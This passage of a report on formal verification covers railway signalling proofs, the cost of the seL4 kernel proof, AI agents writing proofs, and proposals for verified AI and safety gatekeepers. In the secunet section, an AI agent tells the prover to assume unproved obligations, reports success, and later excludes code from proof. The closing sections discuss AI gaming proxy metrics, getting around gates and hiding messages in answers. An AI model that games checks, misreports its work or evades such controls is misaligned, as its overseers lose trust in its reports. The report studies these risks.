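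B is well suited to finding this kind of error. If the specification had included the rule that only one train may occupy the crossover, engineers would have been unable to prove that the third computer preserved it. But they would have had to apply the rule to that computer explicitly, and they might have failed to do so because the design documents did not mention that it had to rebuild the crossover data.

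The independent safety assessor warned MTR in October 2018 that weaknesses in the safety process could lead to an unsafe event. In February 2019 it doubted that the system fully met international standards. MTR postponed the opening but continued the drills. The contractor had produced a safety case and a safety certificate. According to EMSD's consultants, people misread a PowerPoint presentation as permission for the drill.

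### How much the comparison can show

These cases do not show that B products are safer, because the B record consists mainly of successes that suppliers chose to publish, while the other three systems were included because they failed. A fair comparison would cover every system of both kinds, with the operating time and number of faults for each.

The two collisions prove little about whether Thales's SelTrac system is riskier than Alstom's. Singapore's Land Transport Authority says in *Causes for Joo Koon station, Hong Kong MTR incidents different* that SelTrac has been adapted for 86 metros. Even if Alstom's 100 metros have had no similar collision, two collisions on different metros would both fall among the 86 roughly 21 percent of the time if every metro carried the same risk. The two counts may define a metro differently, and SelTrac has had more time to fail because it has been in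 use for decades. Alstom was also Thales's partner in Hong Kong, although MTR's inquiry blamed Thales, as Tsang reported in *MTR Corp blames French contractor Thales*.

The failures all arose where engineers had adapted or extended an existing system. GEST came from a Spanish high-speed line, Singapore was joining new signalling to old, and Hong Kong had added a third computer. Siemens, which uses B, also had trouble with a new custom module on Hong Kong's East Rail Line. MTR Corporation postponed that system's opening in September 2020, and Siemens solved the problem by removing the module, according to International Railway Journal's *Hong Kong East Rail Line signalling upgrade to launch following review*. Suppliers normally use B for the safety subsystems, and this fault was outside them. A proved core can therefore be reused safely only if someone checks that its assumptions still hold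 in the new system.

### Why B remained mostly a metro method

Lecomte and colleagues say that companies adopt formal methods for one of three reasons: a standard requires them, a customer requires them, or they make a task about ten times faster. Formal methods were adopted for smart cards because of a standard, for data checking because of the speed, and for Line 14 and the Flushing line because customers required them. Valancogne (2012), in *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software*, also credits the difficult experience with SACEM and large investments by RATP, SNCF and the research institute INRETS. Few industries have a customer willing to pay for a proof tool and able to judge the results.

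Metros suit the method commercially as well as technically. The main safety rules, such as keeping trains apart and below a speed limit, change little over decades, so Siemens and Alstom can reuse their B models in one city after another and recover the cost of the original proof.

ClearSy had less success outside railways. It used proof with the chip maker STMicroelectronics to develop circuit designs that passed the product tests, but engineers had to describe each system dozens of times in increasing detail, and the work occupied ClearSy's best specialists. ClearSy also modelled car systems for Peugeot, but left out refinement because the models would have become too large and expensive. Other potential customers objected that they did not hire people with doctorates, or that methods for trains moving along a line would not work for aircraft.

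The need for skilled staff is a constraint, though a less severe one than on the early A1 projects. A team using B usually needs one expert, often with a doctorate, and software engineers who are comfortable with abstraction. Lecomte and colleagues found that introductory courses and close support for the first few months were enough to train the engineers. A supplier must also reorganise its development around proof and obtain a code generator for its hardware, which is hard to justify for a single product.

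*Software is infrastructure* cites an analysis by the European project 4SECURail, which projected that adopting formal methods would bring benefits worth about five times the cost. This is a forecast, and ClearSy's own staff had described the economic balance of B as neutral. Customers have also had to insist on proof, which they would hardly need to do if suppliers could generally expect a fivefold return.

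### The case for model checking and testing

Model checking requires fewer changes to a supplier's normal process. Engineers describe the system, and a program explores the states the system can reach. If the program finds a state with two trains in the same block, it shows the sequence of events that led there. This could help with failures like Joo Koon, where the order of events mattered. Eight events that each happen once can occur in 40,320 orders, far more than anyone could try with real trains. But the number of states can become too large to explore, a result for one track layout may not apply to another, and the engineers still have to think of the relevant events.

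Suppliers can combine this approach with B. ProB, a model checker for B, now does much of the track data checking. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* also describes an earlier field demonstration with Thales in which ProB ran a B model live to control trains. ProB responded to each event in 0.03 to 0.14 seconds.

After their collisions, the authorities in Singapore and Hong Kong called for more simulation rather than proof. Roderick Smith, one of EMSD's experts, pointed out that testing can never cover every situation in complex software. But in Hong Kong, one well-chosen test might have been enough to reveal the fault. After the accident, investigators switched to the third computer in a simulator and sent two trains towards the crossover, and the simulated trains collided too. MTR had originally planned to open the new system in May 2018. By November 2022 it expected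 to open it in 2025 at the earliest, according to RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022).

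## What code-level proof costs, and what AI changes

The railway suppliers published few complete cost figures for proved code. The fullest account is for seL4, a small operating system kernel that a team in Australia proved correct down to its C code in July 2009, outside any certification scheme.

### The seL4 proof

seL4 manages memory, threads and messages between programs, and leaves file systems and device drivers to programs outside the kernel. It has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language, according to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*.

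The team wrote an abstract specification of what each operation should do, then a detailed executable specification, then the C code. As in the B method, a proof links each version to the one above it. But seL4's programmers wrote the C by hand to make it fast, whereas B tools generate the code from the last refinement. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break down the labour:

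| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifications and proofs for seL4 itself | 11.5 |
| *Later:* proofs of security properties | 4.1 |
| *Later:* proof that the compiled program matches the C code | 2 |

The proofs for seL4 itself took about five times as much labour as developing the kernel. On LOCK, formal work that stopped at the design added 58 percent to the labour on the trusted software. At 220 working days a year, the seL4 team proved about 3.4 lines a day, within the 2 to 6 that specialists managed on the Encrypted Packet Interface in the 1980s.

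The proof was also much longer than the program. Zhang and colleagues put it at roughly 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C, written for the proof checker Isabelle/HOL. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. *PROMISE* (2026) counted about 66,900 theorems and similar statements in a recent copy.

Klein and colleagues calculate that the seL4 kernel and its original proof cost $362 per line, or about $3.1 million in all. They estimate that applying the same methods to a new kernel would take 8 person-years and cost $127 per line, about twice as much as a conventional kernel with no assurance. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives slightly higher totals of 25 person-years for the original work and under 10 for a repeat.

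The team compares these figures with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for EAL6 certification, which would have put seL4's cost at $8.7 million. The comparison somewhat favours seL4, because the rule of thumb covers complete certification and seL4 never had one. But even an evaluation fee of $750,000, the top of Young's range for EAL4, would have added only $86 per line. The rule of thumb itself is the larger uncertainty, because the team gives no source for it.

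Testing and student projects had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the code proof revealed 144 more, mostly typing errors and misreadings of the specification. The team had found the deeper errors earlier, when it proved that the executable specification matched the abstract one. This lends some support to Neumann's view that proof should begin with the design.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the handling of the processor's caches and the hardware worked correctly. The later proof about the compiled program removed the assumption about the compiler. The 2009 proof also did not cover timing channels, and a proof that seL4 can block them was still in progress in 2026, according to the programme of the project's annual conference (seL4, 2026).

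Proof also slowed the kernel's worst-case response to interrupts. The team could guarantee a response within 481 microseconds, but estimated that about 60 would be possible without verification. The faster design would have let interrupts break into more operations, and each added interruption point would have needed more proofs.

### Keeping the proof current

Every change to the kernel can invalidate part of the proof. Klein and colleagues give four examples:

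| Change | Time to design and write it | Time to update the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2 to 3 days |
| System call that combines existing ones | 1 day | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permission to reply to a message | Not stated | About 1 person-year |

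The last change affected less than 5 percent of the code, but it required a lot of re-proving because it broke rules that the proof relied on throughout the kernel. A developer therefore cannot estimate the effort of re-proving from the size of a change.

Extending seL4's proofs to new hardware now takes much less work. In the seL4 (2025) conference programme, Gerwin Klein reports that the share of the kernel's Arm platforms with a proof rose from 13 to 90 percent in a year. For one new platform, the existing proofs held without any work by proof engineers. INTEGRITY-178B's certificates, by contrast, were for individual processor cards.

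### Why seL4 has no EAL7 certificate

Klein and colleagues say that seL4 provides more assurance than EAL7 calls for, because EAL7 does not require a formal link between the code and the design. This is true of the mathematical proof, but an EAL7 evaluation also includes attack testing by an independent laboratory and checks on how the developer builds and delivers the product.

The seL4 team does not appear to have published a specific reason for not seeking a certificate. *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2021) comes closest to giving one. In these lecture slides, Heiser, one of the kernel's designers, criticises the Common Criteria as costly, too focused on process and no longer relevant to defence buyers in the United States and its closest intelligence allies. The timing supports this explanation, since the NSA stopped supporting the certification of general operating systems in 2011,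 two years after the proof was complete. Other countries would also not have had to fully recognise an EAL7 certificate for a kernel.

Some government users have assessed the seL4 kernel themselves. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre began studying it in 2016, worked out how its proofs fitted the centre's own assurance process, and has since helped build products on it.

### How well AI proves theorems about software

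seL4's proofs are public, so researchers use them to test AI models. In each test, a model receives a theorem that the seL4 team has already stated and has to write a proof that Isabelle accepts.

In the best earlier result, GPT-4 proved 27 percent of 340 theorems. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported proving 52 percent of 660 theorems that the seL4 project considers important, using a model small enough to run on a company's own computers. A month later, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 77.6 percent on a different, larger set. The system it describes asks a small model for one proof step at a time, discards steps that lead to a false statement, and passes unfinished proofs to conventional automatic provers.

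That percentage overstates how much of the work the system can do, because the system succeeds mainly on short proofs. It proved only about 20 percent of the theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines, and the theorems it proved account for 36 percent of all human proof lines. He and colleagues also estimate that the system would save experts 71 percent of their effort. They got this figure by giving the system the beginnings of finished human proofs, so the figure excludes time that experts would lose on false starts. The seL4 team had also already divided the problem into manageable steps, so the system did not have to choose which theorems to prove.

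*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test. It gave AI agents 43 software projects, each with several modules and a fixed set of specifications, and asked for both the code and its proofs in Lean, another proof-checking language. The projects came from existing software in Python, Coq and the verification languages Dafny and Verus. An agent completed a project only if it proved every specification. The best agent completed 27 of the 43. Ten were not completed by any agent, often because the agents tackled each specification separately instead of building up a shared set of intermediate results.

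### An operating system proved by agents

The largest test so far on a complete program used xv6, a Unix-like teaching operating system. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified its 6,657-line kernel in 102 days, with AI agents writing the proofs. The two MIT researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus the cost of renting several cloud computers.

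Their proof covers some things that seL4's leaves out. It applies to the compiled program, including the start-up code, and to a computer with eight processor cores, a disk that writes directly to memory, and power that can fail at any moment. One of the final theorems states that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a listed set of errors. In other respects the proof is weaker than seL4's. It does not rule out one program leaking data to another, and it does not show that the system ever produces any output.

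Kaashoek and Zeldovich do not report how many hours they worked. If both worked full time for all 102 days, they put in about 0.56 person-years. At the rate implied by seL4's figures, about $139,000 per person-year, their xv6 proof would have cost roughly $80,000, or $12 per line. At the same rate, seL4's proof cost about $327 per line, and repeating it would have cost about $96 per line. AI would therefore have cut the cost per line by a factor of 8 to 27. Today's higher salaries would reduce that factor, but the xv6 figure includes building the proof framework from scratch.

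The agents needed a lot of direction. The researchers typed 6,058 prompts, or about 59 a day. They found the agents good at proving a clearly stated specification but "not at all good" at choosing the abstractions that keep a large proof manageable. For example, the agents described every file operation in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks until the researchers made them define files and directories. Several times an agent worked for days without making progress, and the researchers discarded its work and restarted with a more precise goal.

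The agents also wrote far more than people would have. The development has 1.6 million lines, about 240 for each line of the kernel, and takes 81 minutes to check on a 24-core machine.

Repairing the proofs after a change became much easier. The team updated xv6 26 times, and each update moved code to new addresses and broke many proofs. The median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, after an update that changed a specification as well as addresses. Most of these repairs were mechanical, so they are not comparable with the seL4 change that took a person-year.

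### Security software at secunet

A smaller trial at secunet, a German security company, tested whether agents could also write the code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of encryption and network programs in SPARK, a language designed for proof. The collection has 77,700 lines and 49,280 proof obligations, and about 90 percent of the obligations are for code that agents wrote.

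For most of the programs, the proofs show only that certain runtime errors, such as reading past the end of a table, cannot occur. Only a few components, including the AES encryption functions, are proved to calculate the right result. The seL4 and xv6 proofs are much stronger, so the line counts are not comparable.

Philipp estimates that agents reduced human effort by a factor of 20 to 40. The estimate comes from one encryption program, which took about six hours of supervision. A junior developer took six weeks to write and prove a similar one. Philipp calls the comparison "illustrative only".

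Two faults survived the proofs:

- **Encryption.** A routine packed two bits of a message into each number, which was right for the smallest version of the algorithm but wrong for the larger ones. Published test values for the larger versions exposed it.
- **Remote login.** An agent swapped two inputs when calculating the session keys. The connection appeared to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tried the program with a standard one.

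In both cases, as with ROCA, nobody had specified the property that the code violated. When an agent could not prove some proof obligations, it set the prover to assume they were true and then reported success. Philipp found this by reading the code and banned the practice, but the agent later excluded sections of code from proof instead.

### The costs that remain

These projects show a large fall in the cost of writing and repairing proofs. There is less evidence of savings elsewhere.

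**Specifications.** An agent can draft a specification, but a person still has to judge whether it describes the right behaviour. Near the end of the xv6 project, an agent disclosed that the theorem about surviving a power failure was empty, because it assumed the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. The proof was valid. The project's notes mentioned the problem, but the researchers had not read them in full.

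Human experts make such mistakes too. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that one of their specifications was impossible to satisfy or that their reference code was wrong, and this exposed several errors that their manual reviews had missed. AI can therefore help find contradictions, but this method would not reveal a requirement that everyone had forgotten.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small tests on a simulated computer, a real circuit board and a simulated processor design, and found 35 differences from their mathematical model of the hardware. One was serious because the model's disk always handled requests in order, while the simulated computer's disk could reorder them. The theorem about the disk driver therefore did not apply to the machine it was meant for until they corrected the model and revised the proofs that depended on it.

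**Independent evaluation.** A program can check the 1.6 million lines of proof, but someone has to read the definitions that give the main theorem its meaning. For xv6's console theorem, these come to 4,627 lines, about 70 percent of the length of the kernel, plus a standard model of the processor more than four times as long. The evaluation laboratory would still have to attack the product and inspect the developer's process. If it charged the top EAL4 fee, its bill would be about nine times the estimated cost of the xv6 proof.

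A new version of a certified product normally needs another review, even if an AI agent repairs the proof quickly. For example, INTEGRITY-178B would still have needed its second round of NSA penetration tests even with faster proofs.

### Forecasts

The seL4 team predicted that verification would become cheap long before AI could write proofs. *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016), a post on Heiser's blog, set the goal of making verified software cost no more than ordinary software, mainly by generating more of the code and proofs automatically.

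AI has made this forecast more plausible. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by developers of F\*, a language for writing programs and proving them correct, dates the change to late 2025 and says agents can now write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by Galois, a company that does verification for clients, is more cautious. Galois found an earlier version of Anthropic's coding agent surprisingly good at proofs but still dependent on a human "project manager". The xv6 researchers had much the same experience on a far larger project.

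At the 2026 seL4 conference, Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, argued that formal methods are finally ready for ordinary products and that the main remaining obstacles are awkward tools and poor customer support. Anjana Rajan, a former White House official who now runs the software company Atalanta, warned that a system can behave unpredictably even if every component works as proved. The failures at Joo Koon and on the Cambrian line support Rajan's point, because both arose from interactions that nobody had specified.

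The two views are compatible. Proof could become routine for encryption libraries, kernels and other components with stable specifications while remaining rare for whole systems.

### Certifiers and AI-written proofs

None of these AI projects reports that a certifier has accepted its proofs, but the existing rules do not seem to exclude proofs written by AI. DCSSI's evaluators rerun a developer's proofs by machine, which works equally well whoever wrote them. In aviation, an applicant has to qualify a tool only if nobody verifies its output, so they would probably have to qualify the proof checker but not the AI agent. An agent that also wrote the specification would be harder to accept, because no checker can confirm that the specification is right.

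Certifiers have been slow to give credit for code proofs of any kind. The organisers of a panel at the 2026 conference described a deadlock in which authorities will not require formal verification until the tools and services mature, companies will not invest in them without a market, and the market will not grow without a requirement. Cheaper proofs could ease this deadlock by making the investment smaller.

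The European Union may soon give code proofs more credit. June Andronick of the seL4 Foundation told the conference that the drafters of a standard for operating systems under the Cyber Resilience Act had accepted three additions on formal verification, covering correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The earlier draft did not mention formal verification, so the maker of a proved kernel would still have had to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors. The standard is not final. It lists measures that address each security risk, so vendors will probably be able to submit proof as evidence without being required to.

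## Arguments from this record for and against requiring verified AI

### The proposals and where they stand

Proposals to require verified AI draw mainly on two position papers. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that powerful AI should run only as software that carries a machine-checkable proof of its safety. Makers of powerful chips would have to build hardware that runs only such software. They expected the deployed software would generally be ordinary code rather than a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data. AI would discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

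Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a broader scheme, with Tegmark and Omohundro among the co-authors. It has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it does not

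For an AI that designs DNA sequences, the world model would relate molecules to disease, and the specification would set a limit on the risk of harm. The verifier would have to show that each sequence's risk was below that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to 10. They place standardised tests at level 2 and say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

Any such guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan verified for *n* steps is safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Suppose each step lasts a second and *ε* is one in a million. The guaranteed probability of safety is then 99.6 percent over an hour, 92 percent over a day, and almost zero over a year. Matching the rate of one failure in a billion hours associated with Level A would require an *ε* of about 3 in 10 trillion.

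The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper" that would give AI the kind of safety guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The plan has since changed twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had dropped its machine-learning track because ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the track was meant to develop.

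Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, gave a further reason in May 2026, writing in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, and now focuses first on cybersecurity. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, describes a funding call that closed in July 2026 and invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The programme ends in late 2027.

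ARIA's current work is therefore closer to the seL4 proof than to a proof about an advanced AI model. Research on the original idea continues elsewhere. For example, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents should learn world models that people can analyse formally, and should update those models as they act.

### Precedents for a mandate

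Dalrymple and colleagues point out that aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices must pass rigorous safety certification. They argue that AI systems may soon be just as critical and should meet standards at least as strict. This is a good argument for demanding strong evidence before deployment, but a weaker one for demanding proof, which neither Level A nor SIL4 requires. The tests and reviews behind most Level A software would fall well short of level 8 on the verifier scale, so Dalrymple and colleagues are asking AI developers for more than the aviation industry delivers.

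Aviation regulators rely heavily on evidence about how engineers wrote and checked the software. That evidence is less informative when a system's behaviour comes from training, which is a reason to ask for more from AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug approval in the United States, where a company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before selling a new drug. But drug companies rely on clinical trials, which are experiments. The comparison supports making developers show that a product is safe before they sell it, but it does not settle what kind of evidence they should provide.

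The same comparison supports a better argument. Companies invest heavily in trials because they cannot sell drugs without them. Certification has worked similarly where suppliers had no easier option, as with Level A and RATP's contract for Line 14. A law that allowed no lower grade would put AI developers in the same position.

Such a law would still need to define which systems it covered. Dalrymple and colleagues would place the burden of proof on developers above "some risk or capability thresholds". A developer near the threshold would have a strong incentive to argue that its system fell below it. Boeing's hazard assessment put MCAS at Level C, with fatal results, so regulators would have to check a developer's classification as carefully as its proofs. They would also have to resist pressure to waive the rule, since US agencies often waived their own security requirements.

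Another argument for requiring verification is cost. Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to spread the cost of specifications and proof tools over many AI systems, whereas they would have to repeat thorough tests for each one. Siemens and Alstom have similarly spread the cost of their B models, but across metros, which all need much the same safety rules. An AI developer could reuse a specification for controlling a power grid, but it would be little help in checking medical advice.

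The strongest technical precedent is the success of proof on small critical components. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. Line 14's record offers no evidence of resistance to attack, because the metro software had to cope only with accidents. But Ammann acknowledges that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size. AI has greatly reduced the effort proofs require, but even the recent xv6 proof covered fewer than 7,000 lines of code.

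### Weak demand and outdated certificates

Opponents can point to A1 and EAL7 as evidence that customers will not pay for proof. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software but thinks using it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

The A1 record only partly supports this argument, because buyers also avoided the classes just below A1, which required no design proof. A mandate would change the incentives, and cheaper proofs would lower the price.

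ARIA's experience is more recent and more directly relevant. The programme's organisers had hoped to show that AI behind a gatekeeper would be much less risky than a general-purpose chat service. They had thought developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but by 2026 they considered that hypothesis false. Companies had a product that customers wanted and no obligation to put a gatekeeper in front of it. This gives less reason to expect voluntary adoption, but it also suggests why supporters might want a law.

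The problem of outdated certificates, which helped to end the NSA's separation kernel profile, is harder for a law to solve. In late 2025 Dalrymple spoke of four or five leading AI models in roughly a year. At that rate, developers would release 14 to 17 such models in the time INTEGRITY-178B's first evaluation took. Even with faster proofs, a laboratory would have to decide for each new model whether the old specification was adequate.

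A law could let developers deploy updates before the evaluation finished, which would leave people using unevaluated versions. It could instead make them wait, which would also delay security fixes. For a model that changes every few months, the delay would affect nearly every release.

### Dickson's critique and the replies

Dickson (2024) gives the most detailed critique in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing mainly that people can prove things about mathematical descriptions but not about the physical world. Engineers on NASA's Perseverance mission used a formal tool to check the rover's landing software, but that check did not cover the physical landing. By one analysis, software accounted for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission would fail.

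ROCA, EUCLEAK and Qantas flight 72 support this, since each involved something the designers' models or requirements had left out. But Dickson goes too far in writing that no engineered system has a guarantee of this physical kind. ClearSy's engineers proved that trains on New York's Flushing line would stay apart if certain assumptions about equipment and staff held, and that conditional guarantee was useful.

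Martinez Suñe replied that Dickson had misdescribed the goal. The approach proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues does not depend on a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. This answers the charge that they promise perfection, but it does not show how to obtain a trustworthy probability.

#### How detailed a model has to be

Dickson also argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. To know whether a new virus would harm people, researchers would have to simulate its effect on a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

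In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Ammann replies that a model can leave out most details and still be reliable if it errs on the side of caution. Researchers could compare each protein in the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells instead of simulating the body. If none of the viral proteins could let the virus into a cell, the virus could not infect anyone. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies, a drawback Ammann accepts.

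DO-333 calls for the same kind of cautious model in aviation, so the approach is sound in principle. But Ammann's virus-entry test covers only infection. It would miss the sequences Dickson also mentioned that could cause harm if someone inserted them directly into human DNA. The example's specification therefore leaves out a way of causing harm, which is the weakness Dickson's critics need to overcome.

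Omohundro offered a simpler version in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and engineers would have to prove only that the synthesis machine would make nothing else. The board would judge what was harmful, much as designers who use a separation kernel decide which information flows to allow.

Hatfield-Dodds was unpersuaded, and in another comment on the post he called the proposals "vaporware" and dismissed the idea that anyone could verify useful safety properties of this kind. He complained that supporters discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but current and near-future AI in general when arguing that they are necessary. The complaint is fair, and ARIA's change of plan has not resolved it. ARIA cancelled the next funding round for controlling physical systems, although Ammann hopes to return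 to them as the tools mature.

He also wrote that monitoring an AI during use would be "entirely pointless" if people really had a guarantee. But Line 14 uses a coded processor that checks its calculations even though its software is proved, because the proof assumes that the hardware works. Monitoring an AI is useful for the same reason when a proof assumes that a world model is accurate.

#### Matching the proof to the product

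A buyer also has to know that a proof describes the machine or AI service they receive. Dickson doubts that anyone could establish this without continuous physical inspection. Certifiers already take the problem seriously. INTEGRITY-178B's certificates named an exact processor card, and Arbit's staff deliver each data diode in person. Such precautions would be much harder to apply to an AI model running in someone else's data centre. In the 2026 programme thesis, Ammann lists this problem among those that still need research.

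### What is different about AI

The rule for a data diode can be stated in one sentence: data may flow in only one direction. Nobody has written an equivalent rule for a general-purpose chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. To apply it, a verifier would need a detailed model of what people would do with the advice, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A rule against advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful would avoid some of these problems, but verifying it would require a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs.

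Developers could measure something in place of harm, such as the number of complaints, but a capable AI might find ways to keep that number low without reducing the harm. A train control program doesn't search for weaknesses in its own specification, so gaps in an AI's specification may matter more than those engineers have dealt with so far.

Models are also hard to certify because developers train them instead of writing out their rules in code. Under DO-178C, a reviewer can trace the rule about thrust reversers to the line of code that implements it, but in a network trained to recognise runways, no line corresponds to the requirement "do not mistake a road for a runway". Test coverage is little help either, because a network runs much the same arithmetic on every image. A few tests could cover nearly all the code and reveal almost nothing about the cases the network gets wrong.

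Larger networks are harder to verify. Engineers can prove limits on the behaviour of simple networks, but Omohundro, who wants proof to be compulsory, agrees that those methods are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. This is a significant concession, and it is why Omohundro now concentrates on gatekeepers.

### How aviation regulators treat machine learning

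Aviation regulators already face these problems, because manufacturers want to use machine learning for tasks that are hard to program by hand. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives the example of seeing in poor visibility. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* examined why regulators could not reliably apply the existing standards to AI.

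SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A standard for a fairly narrow use of AI has therefore taken about seven years, in an industry with long experience of writing standards.

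By 2023, EASA was applying its own draft guidance to individual projects through special conditions, without waiting for the standard. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and planned a second proposal in 2026 to fit them into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

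The guidance sorts AI by how much people leave to it:

| EASA level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Automates the gathering and analysis of information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Acts or decides under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

These levels do not measure how bad a failure would be, so Level 3 is not equivalent to Level A. The November 2025 proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance that also covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

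In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it wants from applicants. They must define where and how the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, test how well the model handles unusual inputs, and monitor it after deployment. The paper does not mention mathematical proof. EASA is adapting the Level A approach, using evidence about data and training to make up for the missing link between requirements and code.

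EASA insists that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay about the agency's June draft guidance, EASA limits the guidance to narrow AI and considers general AI impossible to certify at present. This is awkward for both sides of the debate. The aviation precedent shows that a regulator can refuse to approve a technology until someone finds adequate evidence, but not that a regulator can certify a general-purpose model by any method, with or without proof.

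For AI-based tools, EASA keeps the principle that a tool may need no qualification if someone independently checks all its output. Proposals for a gatekeeper use much the same reasoning, since the gatekeeper would check what an AI does and the AI itself would remain unverified.

### Verifying the model or verifying a gate

A gate is a small program or device that sits between an AI and the equipment it controls, and blocks any action that would break a safety rule. In one design Ammann describes, a capable AI normally runs the system while a simple, trusted backup controller stands by. The gate lets the AI continue only while the backup could still bring the system to safety.

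Suppose an AI drives a train at 20 metres per second, and a gate checks it once a second. The engineers assume that the train can speed up by at most 1 metre per second every second, and that its emergency brake slows it at the same rate. In the worst case:

- During the next second the train travels 20.5 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
- It then needs 21² ÷ 2 = 220.5 metres to stop.

The gate therefore lets the AI drive for another second only if at least 241 metres of track are free, and otherwise applies the brake. If the train could stop safely before a check, it can still do so afterwards, so by induction it never runs out of track. The proof does not depend on how the AI works, and would hold even if the AI tried to cause a crash.

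It does depend on the brake. If wet rails halved the braking rate, the train would need 461.5 metres in the worst case, and a gate that still used the old figure could apply the brake 220 metres too late. Engineers would have to choose a cautious braking rate or measure the conditions.

| | Whole model | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| What someone must prove | Every output of the model is acceptable | The gate blocks every action that breaks its rule |
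| What the proof covers | Billions of learned numbers | A small program or device designed for proof |
| After the developer retrains the model | The proof may no longer apply | The proof still applies if its assumptions hold |
| Closest precedent | None at this scale | Data diodes and train protection systems |
| Main remaining risk | The specification leaves out some kinds of harm | The rule leaves out some kinds of harm, or the AI finds a way around the gate |

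A gate avoids much of the trouble with size and updates, and it suits tasks with a clear physical limit. Ammann mentions electrical grids and supply chains as good candidates. The gate also needs a safe alternative to whatever it blocks. A train can stop, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car. The backup must drive the car to safety, and may itself be hard to verify.

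A data diode is no use if the two networks have another connection. Likewise, an AI behind a gate could do harm through any channel the gate does not control, including conversations with its operators. Ammann accepts that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify what is safe to say in ordinary language.

Even a correct answer can carry a hidden message if the AI has several correct answers to choose from. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is unique. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which would convey at most one bit. That would still be a covert channel, since 800 such responses could carry a 100-character message.

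A law could require verification of dangerous equipment instead of AI models. Omohundro says that today's DNA synthesis machines let anyone make anything. A rule requiring a verified gate on each machine would apply whether a person or an AI wrote the request, and the machine's maker would not need access to the AI model. The rule would not address harm that requires no special equipment, such as fraud or manipulation.
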